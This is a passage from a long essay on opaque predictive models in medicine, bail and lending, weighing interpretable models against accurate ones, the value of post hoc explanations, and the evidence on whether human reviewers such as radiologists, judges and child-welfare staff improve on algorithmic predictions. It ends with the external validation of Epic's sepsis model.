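Rudin's group has also built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of typical sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But the comparison is informative because people already know what a bird's head is. If a network matched two patches of pancreas by their texture, a radiologist looking at the two grey patches would still not know what they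 had in common.

The loss of accuracy therefore has to be measured for each task. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. A hospital would then know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model, and developers would at least have to try building one.

### Whether the accuracy reaches patients

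A more accurate system may still not help patients. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that a diagnosis improves someone's health only if a doctor interprets it correctly and acts on it. Experts are especially likely to reject an algorithm's advice, and more so after they see it make a mistake or when they cannot tell how it works.

In a hypothetical example, doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. An opaque model is right 92% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases. A readable model is right 88% of the time, and doctors follow it in 90% of cases. If doctors are no more likely to follow either model when it is right than when it is wrong, they are right 86% of the time with the opaque model (the average of 92% and 80%) and 87.2% of the time with the readable one.

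Hatherley and colleagues conclude that doctors' preference for readable models can be a good reason to build them, even if the preference is a prejudice. But a hospital may be able to change that preference. Babic and colleagues cite growing evidence that people accept an algorithm's predictions more readily if they can interact with it, for example by changing the inputs and seeing what happens. London can also reply that the trials he asks for would measure patients' outcomes, which would already include the effects of doctors ignoring the model. The objection is a good one against choosing a model by its accuracy alone, but London does not recommend doing that.

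### Explanations added afterwards

Keeping the opaque model and adding a post hoc explanation may not spare a hospital the choice. Babic and colleagues call this approach "fool's gold" because the explanation comes from a second model that only imitates the first one's outputs. It leaves the user with what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the first model works. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation.

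Rudin argues that a second model built to explain the original must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. The explanation can also be misleading when its predictions are right. Suppose the original model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. The second model could reproduce most of the predictions using race and report that a man is high-risk because he is Black, although the original never used his race.

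*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful even if it does not accurately describe how the system works. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their conclusions. The paper cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used a model to help them look for lung lesions on X-rays. When the radiologists also saw maps of the areas that had influenced the model, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate, and more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule incorrect ones.

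That experiment is good evidence that explanations can help with factors people recognise. A radiologist who sees that a model has highlighted a rib instead of a lesion knows to ignore the prediction. If the model responds to an unnamed factor, the highlighted area may look normal whether the prediction is right or wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also concede that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, which is what a hospital would most want to know about an unnamed factor.

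Both sides leave room for using explanations in research. Babic and colleagues accept that imperfect explanations can suggest hypotheses to test. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi holds a similar view, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. She argues that advice that seems transparent can make people overconfident, and that explanations are better used to audit models for flaws. A doctor with one patient has to decide whether to believe an explanation, but an auditor can check the flaw it suggests on thousands of cases.

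### Trust based on past reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people can have good reason to trust a model without any explanation of it. They point out that if a second program explains the first, someone needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. They instead propose "computational reliabilism", the view that a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the model is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

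They list four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can compare the model's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result persists when they vary the model's assumptions, look at how well similar systems have worked, and ask experts to assess the results.

The last kind of evidence is weak for an unnamed factor, since experts cannot assess a pattern they do not recognise. They can check the diagnosis later, but that adds to the record of past results rather than providing separate support. The record is also hard to apply to a new hospital. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. A doctor in a third city would need to know which of the two hers resembles in the ways that matter to the system, and she cannot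 learn that from a list of past successes.

Durán and Jongsma do not think that trusting a result is enough to justify acting on it. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. In a published reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

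In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan (2022) asks what people can learn about the world from an opaque model. She thinks the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty. Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, which places two kinds of coin on a board. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. People can learn from the simulation without knowing how a programmer wrote it, but they need evidence that real people move house for similar reasons.

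Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence connecting it to the world |
|---|---|
| Melanoma, from photographs of skin | Strong: doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer |
| 78 diseases, from medical records | Partial: some predictions seem to depend on which tests doctors chose to order |
| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Weak: the network responded partly to grooming and to how people pose |

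The third network picked out the gay man from a pair of men 91% of the time when given five photographs of each. Its developers treated this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation, but high accuracy did not make up for the missing evidence. Sullivan replies that grooming has nothing to do with such hormones, and that other research counts against the theory.

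Opacity hardly varies between the three models Sullivan compares, so it cannot be the only thing that limits what people learn from them. But knowledge about moles supports the first network only if the network responds to the mole rather than something else in the photograph. Sullivan accepts that researchers need a rough idea of what a model responds to, for instance from saliency maps. When nobody can name the factor, researchers often lack even that, so they do not know what evidence to look for. Obermeyer's team could propose scarring as an explanation only after morphing showed them a particular change in the heartbeat.

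### Predicting where the model will fail

The most serious problem with an unnamed factor is that nobody can predict where a system that relies on it will fail. Yoon and colleagues describe a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It could score as well as a program that recognised the animals. People who don't know about the snow can only wait for mistakes, but once they know, they can predict without testing the program that it will misclassify a wolf standing on grass.

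A hospital that knows the factor can also tell which changes are harmless. If a model responds to scarring, a new scanner matters only if it shows scars differently. If nobody knows what the model responds to, a new scanner, a software update or a commonly prescribed new drug could each make it fail, alone or in combination. Ten such changes, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. London recommends testing to find the conditions under which a model works, but researchers can vary only the conditions they think of.

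In an invented example, an opaque model is right 92% of the time at most sites but only 70% of the time at sites where its factor fails. A readable model is right 88% and 86% of the time at the same two kinds of site. If q is the share of sites where the factor fails, and all sites have the same number of patients, the average accuracies are

opaque: 0.92(1 − q) + 0.70q = 0.92 − 0.22q

readable: 0.88(1 − q) + 0.86q = 0.88 − 0.02q

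They are equal when 0.04 = 0.20q, so the readable model is better once the factor fails at more than one site in five. The table's last column shows the accuracy if each site could first find out which model works better there.

| Share of sites where the factor fails | Opaque model | Readable model | Better model at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 89.8% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
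| 20% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| 40% | 83.2% | 87.2% | 89.6% |

The break-even point depends on how badly the opaque model fails. If its accuracy fell to 50% instead of 70%, the readable model would be better once the factor failed at more than one in ten sites. This comparison also counts all mistakes as equally harmful.

A developer rarely knows q, and a few successful tests elsewhere reveal little about it. If the factor fails at one site in five, two randomly chosen sites will both look fine 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The chance that every tested site looks fine doesn't fall below 5% until 14 sites have been tested. Researchers also choose test sites based on where data are available, rather than at random.

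The last column supports London's best reply, which is that a hospital does not need to know why a model fails if it can easily find out whether it fails on the hospital's own patients. In this example, testing the opaque model on 100 local cases would almost always be enough to distinguish 92% accuracy from 70%. That is practical when a biopsy confirms or rules out a diagnosis within weeks. It is much harder for sudden cardiac death, because at the rate in the Swedish data, a hospital would have to follow about 20,000 patients for a year to observe 100 deaths. The result of a local test also stops being valid when something relevant changes, and if nobody can name the factor the model uses, nobody knows which changes are relevant.

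A readable model can fail unexpectedly too, for instance if a hospital changes its rules about who gets a blood test that the model uses. But when its predictions go wrong, doctors have a short list of variables to check.

### When the person judged is owed reasons

A readable model may lead to better results, but in some decisions the person affected may also be entitled to know the reasons. Babic and colleagues generally put accuracy first in medicine, but they would give up some accuracy in a system that decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, so that everyone could know the rules in advance. Members of the public also seem to think that the importance of explanation depends on the setting. In a study of citizens' juries that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite, participants were less likely to value explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

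Bail and credit are more like the dialysis case than like diagnosis. A patient and a doctor usually want the same thing, and the patient can refuse treatment, but defendants cannot refuse when a court jails them to protect other people. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that institutions owe people explanations because people need them to stand up for their own interests, by planning around the rules beforehand and challenging mistakes afterwards.

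Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined bail decisions. If each of the 130 entries on a form has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. Defendants need to see the entries to check them, and they need to know how much each one counts to tell whether an error affected the decision.

A rejected borrower also wants to know what to change. A lender might write that the application would have succeeded with $1,000 less debt. If the real reason was an unnamed factor correlated with debt, the borrower could pay off the $1,000 and be rejected again. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring describe a similar case, in which a manager cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but actually objects to how it would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money will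 not change the decision.

Ludwig and Mullainathan found a link between defendants' grooming and whether judges jailed them, which suggests that judges may not give their real reasons either. An opaque model might therefore replace a process that was already partly hidden. That weakens the case for leaving decisions to judges, but it does not help a defendant who wants to challenge the model.

Defendants also have an interest in accuracy. Someone jailed because a readable model misjudged the risk has a complaint, even if the court can explain how the model reached its score. The conflict between accuracy and explanation may be less severe in bail and lending than in medicine, because bail and lending data are mostly tables of named variables, and Rudin's evidence suggests that readable models lose little accuracy on such data. Unnamed factors have their clearest advantage in medical images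 and tracings, which are usually used to help the patient.

Lenders could also use an opaque model only to approve people whom a readable model would reject. Few applicants demand reasons for getting a loan. Applicants rejected by both models could see why the readable model rejected them, but not why the opaque one did. This approach would therefore reduce the number of people without a full explanation, but not to zero.

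## Whether human review can catch what the reviewer cannot see

Hospitals and courts rarely use an opaque model without human review. A doctor or judge sees the prediction and can override it, which leads many people to accept a model they would otherwise distrust. Whether this review improves decisions depends on what information the reviewer has that the model lacks.

### Adding facts and checking the model

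In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that accurately predicts whether a certain man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Someone who learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. It has no term for broken legs, and could hardly have one, because they would be too rare in its data.

A reviewer can add facts of this kind without understanding the model. For example, emergency doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to judge from nine facts about a patient whether internal bleeding is dangerous. The score does not include blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

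Reviewers can sometimes check how a model interpreted the inputs it had. For example, a radiologist can tell when a model has mistaken a rib for a tumour. Reviewers mostly cannot do this when the model relies on a factor that people cannot name, because a scan like those REDMOD flags can look normal whether the flag is right or wrong.

Human review can get worse when the reviewer can name only part of the factor an algorithm uses. A cardiologist who dismissed every flagged heart tracing without a visible slur would be ignoring most of what the model responds to.

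### When overriding reduces errors

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people and gets 80 wrong, and a reviewer reverses 100 of its predictions. If she picks them at random, about 8 will be errors and 92 will have been correct, so the total rises to 80 − 8 + 92 = 164 errors. In general, if the model makes E errors, the reviewer reverses R predictions, and a share q of those were wrong, the number of errors afterwards is

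E − qR + (1 − q)R = E + R(1 − 2q)

Review therefore helps only if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong.

| Wrong predictions among the 100 reversed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (chosen at random) | 8 | 92 | 164 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 (every error found) | 80 | 20 | 20 |

In the second row, the reviewer catches half of the model's errors, five times as many as she would by chance, but the result still has more errors than the model made alone. The task gets harder as models improve. If the model made only 20 errors, reversing 100 decisions would do harm even if those included all 20, because the other 80 had been correct.

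The rule changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a disease does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, changing a "no" to a "yes" is worthwhile when more than one in ten of the changed cases have the disease. Changing a "yes" to a "no" is worthwhile only if more than nine in ten are healthy. A reviewer with modest knowledge may therefore improve decisions when changing "no" to "yes" but make them worse when changing "yes" to "no".

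### Testing whether experts know something the model does not

Comparing the accuracy of experts and algorithms does not show whether the experts have useful information of their own. A doctor might know a decisive fact about some patients but weigh everything else so poorly that a simple score is more accurate overall.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that separates the two. They look for pairs of patients whose recorded inputs are identical. If doctors know nothing beyond those inputs, which of the two they admit to hospital should be unrelated to which of them fares badly. In symbols, the hypothesis is

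Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

meaning that the outcome Y and the expert's judgement Ŷ are independent among people with the same inputs X. The researchers swap the two decisions in a random selection of pairs, count the errors again, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the real decisions almost always produce fewer errors than the swapped ones, the doctors must be using something that the inputs lack.

They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with internal bleeding. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all the patients needed it. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients in danger, compared with the doctors' 99%.

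Yet the doctors did know something that the inputs left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions within each pair changed the number of errors in 44 pairs. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. The study counted urgent treatment as a sign that a patient had needed admission, but being in hospital may itself make urgent treatment more likely. The researchers reply that a different specialist usually decides on that treatment, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

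The test does not carry over directly to images because no two scans are identical. Researchers can instead pair patients with the same model score. This reverses the roles in the added-value regression by testing whether the doctor's judgement adds anything to the model's score.

Knowing that experts add something on average does not show when to listen to them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that every available model fails to tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every model f under consideration,

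| Cov( f(X), Y | X ∈ S ) | ≤ α

where α is small. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, so within such a group no model's prediction is more than weakly related to the outcome. The researchers then fit a regression that predicts the outcome in each group from the expert's judgement alone. For every model f, they prove that

E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

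with all the averages taken within the group. Apart from the small term 2α, the regression is at least as accurate as the best model, and its advantage grows with how much the expert knows. If the expert's judgement is unrelated to the outcome, β is zero and the regression ignores it.

One study used eight models and three radiologists to check 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. All eight models predicted a collapse in the same 148 patients, or 29.6%. Among these patients, the radiologists could partly distinguish those who had a collapse from those who didn't. The first radiologist identified 84.0% of those with a collapse and cleared 42.9% of those without one.

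The radiologists' judgement was useful evidence for adjusting a probability, but letting any one of them override the models would have reduced the number of errors by at most one. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, so following the models would have produced 42 errors. Following the first radiologist instead would have corrected 18 of those errors and added 17, leaving 41. Following the third would also have left 41, and following the second would have left 51.

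The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, so they were checking how the models used their inputs rather than adding facts. But a majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answers. If a model had based its answer on a factor that radiologists cannot see, that answer would have counted as a mistake if it differed from the vote.

### Experiments with people and models together

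*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the spread between participants.

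People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). A hospital with no model can therefore expect to gain from giving one to its doctors. But if the model is more accurate than the doctors, the hospital can expect decisions to be less accurate when doctors make the final decision than when the model decides alone.

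The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One study in the review used the same screen and a model of the same accuracy for two of its tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
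| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the model is wrong. People do not know which words matter in spotting fake reviews, and when they checked the model's answers on that task, they made the results worse. Even an experienced specialist faces much the same problem when the model relies on a factor that no one has named.

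Neither explanations nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those showed a small gain that could easily have been chance.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), by the same team, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Studies that divided the work between people and AI had better results, and explanations were now associated with a larger improvement over people alone. Both findings compare different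 experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain them. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied what goes wrong within individual decisions, which an average over many tasks cannot show. Each of 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with a model's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both.

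The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the model's predictions did not, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. With the predictions, they became more accurate when the model was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

The researchers found two errors that together reproduce this pattern. The radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, which alone would only have limited the benefit. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

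An invented example shows how the second error can do harm. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. She sees a shadow that is six times as common in people who have the disease, so the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%. The model then raises an alert. If it responded to the same shadow, the alert adds no new evidence and the chance is still 40%. If she treats the alert as new evidence of the same strength, she multiplies the odds by six again and gets 80%.

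When the factor has no name, she cannot tell which answer is correct, because the model may have responded to the shadow, to something she cannot see, or to both. The same problem arises when a reviewer adds facts. A doctor who raises a predicted risk because the patient is 85 may be counting age twice, since a network can estimate age from a retinal photograph. A broken leg is a safe reason to override a formula only because its inputs could not have reflected the injury.

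Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should assign cases, given the errors radiologists make. For most patients, the best choice was either the model alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Few cases were best assigned to a radiologist using the model's prediction, but many more would have been if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so it too could not identify cases where a model was right and the experts were wrong.

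### Explanations and a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is relying on the wrong thing. In an online experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, including one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

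| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 64.0% |

The explanations were saliency maps, and in the biased versions the highlighted areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis. The 2.3 percentage point difference between the last two rows could have been due to chance. Many of the clinicians did not know that models could be biased in this way, so training might help.

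This test was easier than one involving an unnamed factor would be, because the clinicians had all the information they needed to diagnose the patient themselves, and age is a factor everybody can name. They still followed the model, an error called automation bias, in which people rely on a system despite available evidence that it is wrong. If maps did not reveal a bias towards older patients, they are unlikely to reveal a misleading texture in a pancreas.

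### Judges who override an algorithm

Experiments may understate how carefully people review real decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and developed methods to account for the selective labels problem.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made overrides that were no better than random, like the reviewer in the first row of the override table. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges therefore have useful knowledge, but if a court gives every judge the same freedom to override, most of the overrides will come from judges who do worse than the algorithm.

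Judges also respond to pressures unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants barely changed.

Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice takes less of the blame if the release goes wrong. A reviewer with that incentive has little reason to look for the algorithm's mistakes.

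### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 a program gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, but it miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions on 11,802 reports.

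The staff did use the program. Among families whose correct score was high enough to call for an investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% after. But the staff also used their own judgment. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, they investigated almost 60% of reports, compared with about 30% of other reports with the same displayed scores. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited and 15% of the others.

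Staff were less successful when the program wrongly labeled a report for investigation. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a report with this label. They investigated 57% of the reports labeled by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with the label and about 45% of all reports to the hotline. Some of the families labeled by mistake may have needed a visit for reasons the score did not cover.

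De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two conditions that probably helped. Staff could hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the program had misread them. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed.

As in the broken-leg case, the staff were therefore mostly compensating for facts that the program had lost and they still had. The study does not show that they would have noticed if the program had read every record correctly but responded to a misleading pattern in the records.

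### When a model and its reviewers miss different cases

A hospital can find out what a model and the hospital's doctors would each contribute by running the model without showing anyone its output. Northwell Health, a large American hospital network, did this with a program that looks for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. The program processed 3,856 CT scans while radiologists read them as usual. Specialists then reviewed the scans on which the program and the radiologists disagreed. The results appeared in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in September 2026.

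The AI program and the radiologists agreed on more than 96% of scans, according to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026). The program found 84.6% of the confirmed aneurysms and the radiologists found 71.8%, but the radiologists' positive findings were right more often (92.7% against 78.2%). Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* adds that the program found 55 aneurysms missing from the radiologists' reports and raised 46 false alarms, while the radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the program had missed.

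| Rule for reporting an aneurysm | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist saw it | 140 | 55 | 11 |
| The program flagged it | 165 | 30 | 46 |
| Either did | 195 | 0 | 57 |
| Both did | 110 | 85 | 0 |

The zeros are misleading because the specialists reviewed only disagreements, so nobody looked for aneurysms that both the program and the radiologists had missed. The radiologists found 110 of the 165 aneurysms that the program found, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all aneurysms, there were about 210 in total, and both missed about 15. The number missed by both is probably higher, since very small aneurysms are hard for either to find.

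Accepting every finding from either the radiologists or the program would have produced 57 known mistakes, compared with 66 for the radiologists alone and 76 for the program alone. A radiologist who reviewed the program's 101 extra findings could reduce the mistakes further, because an aneurysm is visible once it is pointed out. The specialists in the study confirmed 55 of these findings and rejected 46. A radiologist cannot check a model's finding this way when it flags a pancreas that looks normal.

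The balance between extra detections and false alarms also varied within the hospital network. The program found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms among inpatients, but it found only four additional aneurysms and raised more false alarms among outpatients.

The radiologists never saw the program's findings, so the study measured what a good reviewer could gain, not what radiologists would have done. Experiments in which radiologists do see such findings have had mixed results. Health Imaging's *AI model slashes cerebral aneurysm interpretation times* reports that with one model, the AUC of less experienced radiologists rose from 0.842 to 0.881 and that of senior radiologists from 0.853 to 0.895. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, another model did not improve readers' sensitivity and made them slower.

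In both kinds of experiment, readers know when they have help, which may change how carefully they look. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, the protocol for a Chinese trial, criticises earlier studies for this and describes a planned double-blind comparison that will follow patients' outcomes.

Checking extra findings also takes time and can lead to needless follow-up. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, a program reread routine brain scans and picked up 63 of 67 possible aneurysms that the original reports had left out. Experts judged 34 of the 63 unlikely to be aneurysms.

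### Reviewers who lose the skill to disagree

Many reviewers in these studies had learned their work without a model, but the protection this gives may fade once they start using one. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using a program that highlights growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They looked only at examinations done without the program. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the program was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterward.

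The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the program, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same period. *AutoAnalysis* notes that the experiments it covers do not show how working with AI affects skills over time, so the evidence remains thin.

People who start with a model may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% lower when they later took an exam without the chatbot. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. School mathematics differs from reading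 scans, but a trainee radiologist who always sees the model's answer first is learning under similar conditions.

When doctors lose skill, it matters most for known factors, because they could never see the unnamed ones. A doctor may be the only person who would notice that the model has missed an ordinary, visible tumour.

### The charge that review makes bad systems look safe

Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such laws and guidance documents. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies then create "a false sense of security", because an agency can justify adopting a flawed system by saying that somebody will catch its mistakes. When nobody does, the clerk or social worker who approved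 the decision is blamed.

The Allegheny study counts against the broadest version of this claim, since staff there did catch some mistakes. It is less of a problem for Green's proposal. He wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that its form of review works, and to obtain public approval before starting. Allegheny County could have cited its own results as evidence. Green does not want governments to remove the reviewers or ban algorithms.

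His criticism is strongest when a prediction relies on factors that no one has named. A doctor who signs off on a prediction she cannot check adds little to the decision beyond her name. If the hospital counts her signature as a safeguard, it may skip the tests for shortcuts that could have found the problem.

### Forms of review that the evidence favours

When a model relies on a factor no one has named, a reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the image the model used. For patients flagged by the heart-tracing model, heart monitors would supply that evidence because they record dangerous rhythms directly. A second cardiologist looking at the same tracing would not add independent evidence. Where a further test is cheap and safe, a hospital can use the model to choose who gets it, and doctors can decide on treatment once they have the result.

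A model's score can also determine how much human review each case gets. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, a program scored mammograms for risk. One radiologist read those with low scores, and two read those with the highest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to results published in 2025, radiologists in the program group detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. They also saw the program's output, so the trial cannot separate the effect of assigning readers by score from the effect of seeing the output.

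When a hospital wants both a doctor's opinion and a model's prediction on one case, the doctor can record her opinion before seeing the prediction. A regression fitted to past cases then combines the two, which avoids the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found. Recording the unaided opinion also keeps doctors in practice and shows whether their accuracy is slipping. A reviewer who knows a "broken-leg" fact, meaning a rare and decisive one that the model lacks, still needs a way to override the result. The reviewer should write the fact down so that others can check whether the model already had it.

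Hospitals can test whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes by giving them old cases with known outcomes, some that the model got right and some that it got wrong. To test review of an unnamed factor, the set should include errors that only that factor could have caused, such as errors on images from a scanner on which the model fails. If reviewers approve these as readily as the other cases, their review doesn't protect against that kind of failure.

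Recording overrides would show which reviewers resemble the successful tenth of judges, but collecting enough of them takes time. If 60 of a judge's 100 overrides turn out to be right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely distinguishes her from someone guessing at random. Selective labels also mean that a court can score only the overrides that released someone.

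## Setting the conditions of use and monitoring the system

A reviewer who cannot see a factor is unlikely to notice when it stops predicting the outcome. A hospital or lender therefore needs other ways to detect the failure, and should choose them before acting on the model's output, because some tests become impossible once staff depend on the model. The best-known failure after adoption is that of a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals installed.

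### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic developed it using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the University of Colorado's health system reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model.

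Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 70 involved sepsis. The model flagged about 180, but only about 22 of those involved sepsis.

Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called these codes imprecise, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order them when they suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already noticed the problem.

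Antibiotics are a factor anyone can name, and people could have read the model, a kind of weighted sum, if Epic had published it. Because Epic kept it secret, hospitals could judge the model only by its results, much as they would with an unnamed factor. Those results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

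Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems.

| Version and test | AUC | Positive predictive value |
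|---|---|---|
| First version, Epic and Colorado | 0.76 to 0.83 | Not given |
| First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | 12% |
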